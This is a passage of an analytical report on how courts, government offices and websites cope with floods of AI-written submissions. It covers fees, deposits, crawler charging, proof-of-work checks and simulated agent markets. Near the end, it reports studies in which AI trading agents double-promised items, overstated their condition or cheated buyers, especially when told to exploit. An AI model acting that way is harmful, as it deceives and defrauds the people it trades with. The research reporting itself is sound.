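Governments explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%) and made small changes to the service's design in 13 (15%). Most measures were narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI, but some were well aimed. The Netherlands, for example, stopped companies that challenge property valuations on owners' behalf from collecting fees on certain requests.

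Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to keep most services running, because it did so in earlier surges. But friction deters poorer people and those with weaker digital skills most, and in the courts it can cut them off from justice. More capacity would avoid that harm, but takes much longer to build. Suppose the parking office receives 110 appeals a day and can decide 100. If it introduces a fee after 20 working days, it has a backlog of 200 appeals by then. If it instead starts rebuilding its portal that day and the work takes 500 working days, the backlog is 5,200 when the new portal opens.

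An office that waits for the surge will therefore probably choose the fee. To avoid this, Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find their most exposed services now, add digital identity checks to them, and work out which responses the law allows.

The case for preparing early is strong, but the evidence that friction works is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper includes no measurements of whether any of the responses succeeded. It also cites Australia's return to fees for freedom-of-information requests as a response that appears effective, but elsewhere describes the government as having only considered those fees.

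### Rate limits and closed channels

A limit of three open appeals per driver would stop one person from filing hundreds, but it would hardly affect 1,000 drivers who each have one fine, or a company that files one appeal for each of them. The limit also works only if the office can tell drivers apart, which is why Schmitz and colleagues strongly emphasize digital identity.

Limits on the number of requests don't help with length either. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous. A page limit would suit those cases better, provided people with complicated problems can ask for more space.

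Blocking senders by internet address is quick but crude. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities did this during a public consultation. People in the same household, office or library often share an address, so one block can silence several people, and a determined sender can get around the block by switching to another connection.

An institution can also close a channel altogether, as Clarkesworld did with story submissions. It later reopened, saying it could tell human writing from AI writing well enough, but Schneier on Security points out that nobody knows how long its method will work. If the parking office closed its portal and accepted only letters, an agent could use an online service that prints and mails them. Requiring drivers to come in person would stop the agent, but it would cost some drivers half a day's pay.

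### Fees and refundable deposits

Suppose the office receives 300 appeals, of which 60 are valid. It accepts every valid appeal and mistakenly accepts one in ten of the others. Agents write the appeals, so filing costs drivers almost nothing. Of the valid appeals, 40 concern a $60 fine and 20 a $15 late charge. Of the invalid ones, 200 concern a $60 fine and 40 a $300 towing bill.

The office then introduces a $20 fee. The 200 drivers with invalid appeals against a $60 fine would each pay $20 for an expected gain of $6, so they all drop out. But the 20 drivers with valid complaints about a $15 charge drop out too, because winning would leave them $5 worse off.

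If the $20 is a deposit that the office returns to anyone who wins, those 20 drivers do file. The 200 drivers with invalid appeals against a $60 fine still don't file, since they would lose the deposit nine times out of ten. Neither charge deters the 40 drivers with towing bills, whose expected gain is $30.

Now suppose that a quarter of the drivers in every group don't have $20 to spare. The deposit shuts them out just as the fee does, even if they are certain to get it back.

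| Charge | Valid appeals | Invalid appeals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| $20 fee | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| $20 deposit | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| $20 fee, a quarter of drivers lack cash | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| $20 deposit, a quarter of drivers lack cash | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| $20 deposit, waived for drivers who lack cash | 60 | 90 | 150 |

A waiver brings back the 15 valid appeals that the deposit had shut out, along with 60 invalid ones from drivers who now risk nothing. The office still receives half as many appeals as it did without a charge, but it also has to check who qualifies for the waiver.

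The office could instead add $20 to the bill of anyone who loses. This creates the same incentives as a deposit, and nobody needs cash in advance. However, a driver with a good case might not risk owing $80 instead of $60. Schmitz and colleagues also note that such penalties usually need new legislation, and that many jurisdictions forbid any fee for welfare applications.

Deposits also work well only if the office decides accurately. If it wrongly refused half of all valid appeals, a driver with a good case against a $15 charge would be as likely to lose $20 as to gain $15, and would do better not to file. A backlog adds to the problem, because the office holds each deposit until it decides. For a parking office that decides quickly and accurately, a small deposit with a waiver seems the fairest of these charges. It would be a poor choice for a benefits office, whose applicants are the least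 likely to have the money.

### Charging crawlers

Websites can charge for reading too. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how a site can set a price for AI crawlers:

1. The site's owner decides whether each crawler gets free access, has to pay or gets nothing.
2. A crawler requests a page and signs the request with Web Bot Auth, so that nobody else can run up charges in its name.
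3. If the crawler has to pay, Cloudflare replies with the price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required".
4. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price, or leaves. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request.
5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

A crawler whose operator has no billing account with Cloudflare can't pay, so for that crawler the charge works as a block.

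The minimum price is a tenth of a cent per page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*. In the earlier example, a local newspaper lost $8 in advertising when 400 readers got their answer from an assistant. It would need 8,000 paid crawls at that price to recover the $8. At the same price, the 11,329 searches for Finnish music that reached North Carolina's library catalogue in one day would have brought in about $11. At launch, a site could set only one price for all its pages, so a crawler would have paid the same for a demanding catalogue search as for a page of opening hours.

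Little is known about what sites earn. The best figure comes from TollBit, a company that runs a similar paywall for bots. Its chief executive says in Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money* that nearly 20% of its almost 7,000 sites have earned something, from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month. The rest have earned nothing. *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that TollBit's founders, who have an obvious interest in the forecast, expect AI visitors to become publishers' main source of income, but not in 2026.

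One website owner tested charging AI agents one cent per page. The payments went through, but they all came from the owner's own agents and used a test currency with no value (Search Engine Journal's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*).

Cloudflare is now moving towards payment for use. A page may be crawled once and cited in thousands of answers, or crawled repeatedly and never used, so Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes the new scheme, which pays publishers for the uses that buyers report. This probably reflects a page's value better, but publishers, who can count visits to their own servers, cannot count how often an AI company uses their work. Google has a similar pilot in which it alone decides whether a page contributed enough to an answer to earn money.

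Any charge also depends on making the pages hard to take for free. TollBit's chief executive told Tobitt that it helps to slow scrapers down, because paying becomes the easier option if copying an article takes 64 seconds instead of four. But he expects blocking bots to fail in the long run, because it encourages their operators to get better at evading the blocks.

Even Cloudflare does not expect these payments to save the old business model. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but think licensing is unlikely to replace all the lost revenue. Charging is often the wrong aim for a library or a parking office, which wants people to find its catalogue or its rules. It might gain more if crawlers made fewer repeat visits. OpenAI already pays for hints to its crawler about when pages have changed, according to Southern (2026),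 in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

### Charging in computing time

A site can also make visitors' browsers do some work before it sends a page. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects use, gives a new visitor's browser a proof-of-work challenge. The browser receives a random text and has to find a number that, combined with the text, produces a code starting with a set number of zeros. The browser has to try one number after another, but the server can check the answer in a single step. The browser then gets a pass that it can reuse for a while.

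Each character of the code has 16 possible values, so a code with four leading zeros takes an average of 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts to find. A laptop that makes 500,000 attempts a second needs about 0.13 seconds. An old phone that makes 50,000 a second needs about 1.3 seconds. With five zeros, the laptop needs about two seconds and the phone about 21 seconds.

A crawler that had to solve a new four-zero challenge for each of a million pages would need about 36 hours on a processor like the laptop's, which would cost a few dollars to rent. It would need far less time if it kept its pass. The challenge therefore costs too little to stop a large AI company that is willing to solve it. It works mainly against crawlers that can't run the script, or that discard their pass and keep returning from new addresses.

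Making the challenge harder will drive away people with old phones long before it deters a company with a data centre. The challenge also shuts out people who have turned scripts off, and an agentic browser can solve it as easily as any other browser. An easy challenge only on catalogue searches may still be worthwhile for a library under attack from simple crawlers.

### Forms that take less time to process

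The parking office could replace its free-text appeal with a form that asks for the fine's number, the reason for the appeal and a photograph. Software could then reject invalid numbers, flag missed deadlines and merge duplicates before a clerk saw the appeals. South Korea made a small change of this kind when it introduced a service that checks whether court case numbers are genuine.

A clearer form is also easier for agents to fill in. Schmitz and colleagues note that agents still have trouble with complicated logins and pages full of scripts, so a confusing portal may be preventing some of them from filing appeals. If the new form doubled the number of appeals but cut the time spent on each to a third, the office's total work would still fall by a third. The form would need to keep a box for unusual problems, or drivers whose reason isn't on the list would have no way to appeal.

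The office could also make some appeals unnecessary. If a repair crew records that a sign was down from Monday to Thursday, the city can cancel every fine that depended on that sign. Drivers who would never have appealed get their money back too, and better agents cannot defeat the system because nobody has to submit anything. A government that already knows a family's income and number of children could also pay a benefit without waiting for a claim.

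Few governments can do this quickly, because the offices involved have to share records, often under new laws. Schmitz and colleagues say that large projects can take decades.

### AI that sorts submissions

Most of the AI tools in the 21 government cases handle a single step. British planning authorities use AI to analyse the sentiment of public comments, and Brazil uses it to detect AI-generated fake medical certificates.

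The parking office might use AI to sort its 300 appeals. Suppose the tool marks 90% of the valid appeals as promising, along with 20% of the invalid ones. That puts 54 valid and 48 invalid appeals in the promising pile, and 6 valid and 192 invalid ones in the other. If clerks start with the promising pile, most drivers with valid appeals get an answer sooner and the other six wait longer. If the tool automatically rejects everything in the other pile, those six lose their money.

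A clerk's signature may not protect people whose valid appeals end up in the unpromising pile. Only one in 33 appeals in that pile is valid, so a clerk who checks it will agree with the tool almost every time and may stop reading carefully. Cigna's doctors seem to have done the same when they refused claims in 1.2 seconds.

The law limits how far offices can automate decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a sorting tool's advice might count as a decision if clerks nearly always follow it. German administrative law allows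 fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and officials have no discretion.

### The arms race over detection

Applicants will adapt to whatever tool an institution uses. If the parking office's tool favours appeals that mention a photograph, agents will soon mention one in every appeal. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how an employer's AI might try to catch lies that an applicant's AI has written to deceive it, and says it has no good solution.

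In their essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call such contests arms races, because both sides keep improving the same technology for opposite purposes. They do not expect the defenders to win permanently. Yet they think institutions should use AI to help handle the extra submissions, since nobody can take the technology away from the people who send them.

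They also welcome letters to politicians from people who could never have paid for help with writing. They object to fraud, such as when a lobbyist uses AI to write hundreds of letters and passes them off as the views of different citizens. An AI-text detector would flag both the lobbyist and the citizen who needed help.

This is a good reason to check facts and identities rather than writing style. An official who doubts a medical certificate can ask the doctor named on it whether she issued it, and better models don't make that check easier to fool. But Schneier and Sanders's distinction helps less when the senders are honest. Many of the claimants who overload Germany's social courts are real people with real disputes, and their filings are a problem because they are long and often irrelevant.

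Automation is safest where it approves requests using information that applicants can't write themselves. For example, a parking office can let software cancel a fine when the repair crew's records show that the parking sign was down. If the only evidence is the driver's photograph, which AI could have faked, a clerk should decide. The software should never refuse an appeal by itself.

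## How strain spreads from one institution to another

A fee or a limit can shorten the parking office's queue without settling the drivers' disputes. Some drivers will give up, but others may take the same complaint to a court or an ombudsman, whose staff then have more to do.

Strain cascades from one institution to another only if it changes what the first one does and that change gives the second more work or worse information. Two institutions can come under strain at the same time without this happening. Courts and journals have both received more AI-written text since 2023, most likely because everyone got access to the same chatbots, so neither increase necessarily caused the other.

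| Path | What starts it | What reaches the next institution | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced demand | An institution closes a channel or falls behind | The same disputes | Measured for one immigration backlog, plausible for AI surges |
| Lost signals | A degree or publication says less about ability | The job of checking ability | Measured within one job site, plausible between institutions |
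| Withdrawn content | A site shuts agents out | Requests that rest on poorer sources | Conjectured, though many sites do block agents |
| Two-sided automation | One side's agents send more messages | More messages to answer | Plausible |
| Correlated behaviour | Many agents make the same choice | Most of the demand at once | Measured in simulations, plausible elsewhere |

### Displaced demand

A small share of a large office's demand can be more than a small court can handle. Suppose the parking office's new fee deters 900 appeals a month, and one in 20 of those drivers goes to a small traffic court instead. The court used to receive 80 cases a month and can decide 100. It now receives 125, so its backlog grows by 25 a month.

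The immigration cases in Vermont are the closest thing to a measurement of how strain spreads between institutions. Applicants facing delays at an agency turned to a federal court, where self-represented cases rose about 25-fold. AI made it easier to go to court, but nothing suggests that AI-written applications had caused the agency's backlog.

Some institutions deliberately send work to others. When arXiv began requiring computer science review articles to be peer reviewed elsewhere, it left judging them to journals, whose reviewers are already short of time. Nobody knows how much work the rule sends to journals.

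It is harder to say how often a fee or a closed portal has the same effect. Schmitz and colleagues recorded each government service separately, so their 84 cases can't show where deterred applicants went. A better test would compare courts near cities that introduced a fee with courts near cities that did not, before and after the change.

### Lost signals

A degree is useful to an employer because the college has already done the testing. Suppose 90 students graduate from a course and 80 of them can do the work. An employer who hires one at random has an 89% chance of getting a capable graduate. If agents help another 30 students who can't do the work to graduate, the chance falls to 67%. The employer can test applicants itself, but giving 60 of them a half-hour test takes 30 hours of staff time.

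Funders also use publications to judge researchers. According to an essay on Schneier on Security, credit for publications and citations may go to the researchers most willing to submit AI-written papers dishonestly. A funder who stopped trusting publication lists would need experts, many of whom already review for journals, to read the work itself.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect signals to weaken wherever agents can post or apply for jobs in bulk, and think platforms will have to make these actions harder again, for example by charging for each post. They reason from economics and don't measure the effect. The measurements come from within a single job site, where the link between tailored cover letters and callbacks weakened by about half. To test whether the effect spreads from colleges to employers, researchers could check whether employers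 now give less weight to online degrees without supervised exams than to other degrees.

### Withdrawn content

If a medical society blocks agents from its treatment guidelines, a patient's agent might draft an insurance appeal from an outdated copy on another site. The society's decision would then create work for the insurer, whose reviewer would have to deal with an argument based on the wrong criteria.

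It is well established that platforms are trying to keep agents out. Shahidi and colleagues describe platforms doing so through lawsuits, robots.txt and stricter terms of service, and Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default. The idea that these restrictions make agents' answers less accurate is conjecture. Testing it would mean comparing the accuracy of answers on a subject before and after its main sources closed. However, if sites stay open and get nothing for their data, they may stop investing in its quality.

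### Two-sided automation

When a clinic's agent drafts an appeal and the insurer's software answers it, each reply can prompt another. If every message leads to an average of *r* further messages, and *r* is below 1, one appeal produces 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) messages in total, on average. That is two messages if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If staff have to read one message in 20, then 1,000 appeals give them 100 messages to read if *r* is 0.5 and 500 if it is 0.9.

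Agents could raise *r* because they don't tire of writing. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person haggling usually wants to finish, whereas an agent's main limit is computing power. Agents can therefore start earlier, negotiate with many parties at once and keep going for longer. In their example, agents begin negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. But agents could also lower *r*, since a complete first request leaves the insurer with nothing to query. Institutions and the people who deal with them already use AI in such exchanges, but it is not clear which effect is larger.

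### Markets where agents trade with each other

The most detailed evidence on agents that deal with each other comes from simulated markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe one that Microsoft researchers built, in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain,

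*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the order is worth to the customer. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, an agent that buys them for $9 at a suitable restaurant gains its customer $22 − $9 = $13. An agent that pays $9 at a restaurant without music loses its customer $9.

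When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Results were worse when agents had to write their own queries for an ordinary keyword search, though the leading companies' models still beat a rule of buying the cheapest matching meal without checking for seating or music. Lengthening the list from three results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. This complicates the worry about withdrawn content, because an agent may do better with fewer sources if the remaining ones are good.

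Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was sometimes smaller. For example, when hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A restaurant with better food would still lose orders if its owner replied after the lunch rush and a competitor's agent replied in a second. Sellers would therefore have a strong reason to use agents if buyers did.

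The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nothing carried over from one purchase to the next. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied second-hand markets, where one trade can affect later ones. They ran markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days and recorded who owned each item and who had promised it to whom. They then copied each market, put the model they wanted to test in charge of 20 agents, and ran the copy for another seven days.

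In a simulated marketplace, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. With sales targets and deadlines, every model did so more often. When the researchers told agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers never had. In a real market, many of those buyers would complain to the platform, their bank or a small claims court, but the simulation ends before that. The simulated platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so a simple rule change might prevent many double promises.

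Results from simulated markets can be misleading. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a case study in which safety rules seemed to have a strong benefit, but that benefit depended largely on the software around the models. Changing the sellers' incentives also did not consistently change their profits, so it was unclear whether the agents were behaving like sellers at all.

Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *project deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had Claude sell their belongings and buy their colleagues' for a week. Each agent had $100 to spend, and its owner could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also compared parallel runs, some of which gave people a weaker model. It found that the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median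 price of $12, yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat, so the trial is weak evidence of how agents would treat strangers.

### Correlated behaviour

If many people's agents run on the same few models, they may all turn to the same institution at once. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated this over 30 days with 50 companies, each sending one truckload a day, and 20 carriers. Each company's agent ranked three carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with room.

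On the first day, 34 to 38 of the 50 GPT agents put the same carrier first, when an even split would have given it two or three. Agents running on Claude and Gemini also chose that carrier most often. Price changes then spread out the demand. Each carrier adjusted its price daily by 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, so a carrier with requests for four times its capacity charged 30% more the next day, up to a ceiling. Some agents responded by trying cheaper carriers that had no ratings yet.

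Shared models are only part of the explanation. The agents' favourite carrier depended on which carriers were in the market rather than on the model, and a simple scoring formula also sent most loads to a few carriers. Agents that see the same facts and weigh them similarly will often agree, even if different companies built them. That may be why Ezaki and colleagues found no clear effect from dividing the companies among three vendors' models. But showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the companies' gains.

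AI agents seem to concentrate their trade on one seller more than people do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyer needs, as in car repair. When agents traded in these markets, one seller got a much higher share of the trades than in earlier experiments with people. The sellers' agents cheated almost always or almost never, depending on the goal the researchers gave them, while human sellers fell in between.

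Outside simulations, if most chatbots recommend the same court or journal, it may get a surge in submissions while others have room. Vermont's court had a surge when people followed the same online guide. A court could publish its waiting times, as the freight study suggests, so that agents can file elsewhere when their users have a choice. This would help the parking office less, because drivers have no other office to appeal to.

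### Three views of the long run

Hartzog and Silbey take the most pessimistic view in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By an institution they mean the shared norms of a whole field, such as law or higher education, rather than a single court or college. They focus mostly on institutions' own use of AI. They argue that staff lose skills when they hand skilled tasks to machines, that automated decisions remove the moments when someone would have stopped to object, and that colleagues have less to do with each other. In time, they argue, people inside and outside the institution stop believing in it.

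Flooding could start this process, because overloaded institutions turn to AI to keep up. Governments did so in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Other scholars had already argued that careful design can protect institutions, for example by keeping people accountable and letting them check that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that pressure to save time and money gradually weakens these safeguards, and that AI would do substantial harm even if institutions used it as well as possible.

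That last claim is the easiest to test. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians made fewer errors with AI advice. This is evidence against the claim in the short run, but the study didn't test how well they worked after the tool was removed. The argument would be hard to defend if staff who had used AI for years did as well without it as colleagues who had never used it, and if public trust in their institutions didn't fall.

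Shahidi and colleagues are more hopeful. They start from the costs of using a market, such as finding a seller, haggling, writing a contract and checking that the other side complies. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape how people organise firms and markets. Agents could make most of this work very cheap. For example, a buyer who now overpays for a phone contract could have an agent compare every contract available.

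Agents might relieve some of the congestion they cause. Job seekers apply to many employers because they don't know who will accept them. Under deferred acceptance, job seekers would instead rank the jobs once, and employers would rank the candidates. A computer puts each candidate forward for their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the candidates it ranked highest, up to the number it has room for, and the rest go on to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected candidate has any choices left. No candidate and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got. Few markets use this method because ranking thousands of options takes too long, but an agent that knew its user's tastes could do the ranking.

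Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, accept that floods of applications could cancel some of these gains and call the net effect an empirical question. Simulations already cast doubt on the simplest version of their case. They expect capable agents to resist uninformative advertising. In *Magentic Marketplace*, however, fake reviews and credentials won extra payments from several weaker models, with hardly any from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, approached the competitive outcome less reliably than people do. Evidence from real hiring would matter more. If agents became common and employers spent more hours on screening but hired no better, easier applications would have produced little gain.

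A third view is that institutions will muddle through. Schmitz and colleagues take the phrase from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who used it in 1959 for short-term, reactive fixes that keep an organisation running but usually don't get the best result for the public. They describe the strain in their cases as moderate so far. The essay on Schneier on Security adds the hope that some institutions will change in ways that make them stronger.

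The record so far fits this view best. Clarkesworld reopened, curl found a way to keep handling reports, and the German courts are still deciding cases. But the view is hard to refute, since an institution can get much worse and still be running. A service that closed for good, or one where waits kept growing through several rounds of fixes, would be clear evidence against it.

Counting each institution's successes separately could also make muddling through look better than it is. In the earlier example, the parking office would report 900 fewer appeals a month, while the traffic court's backlog grew by 25 cases. If many fixes worked like that, most institutions could report that they were coping while people waited longer overall.
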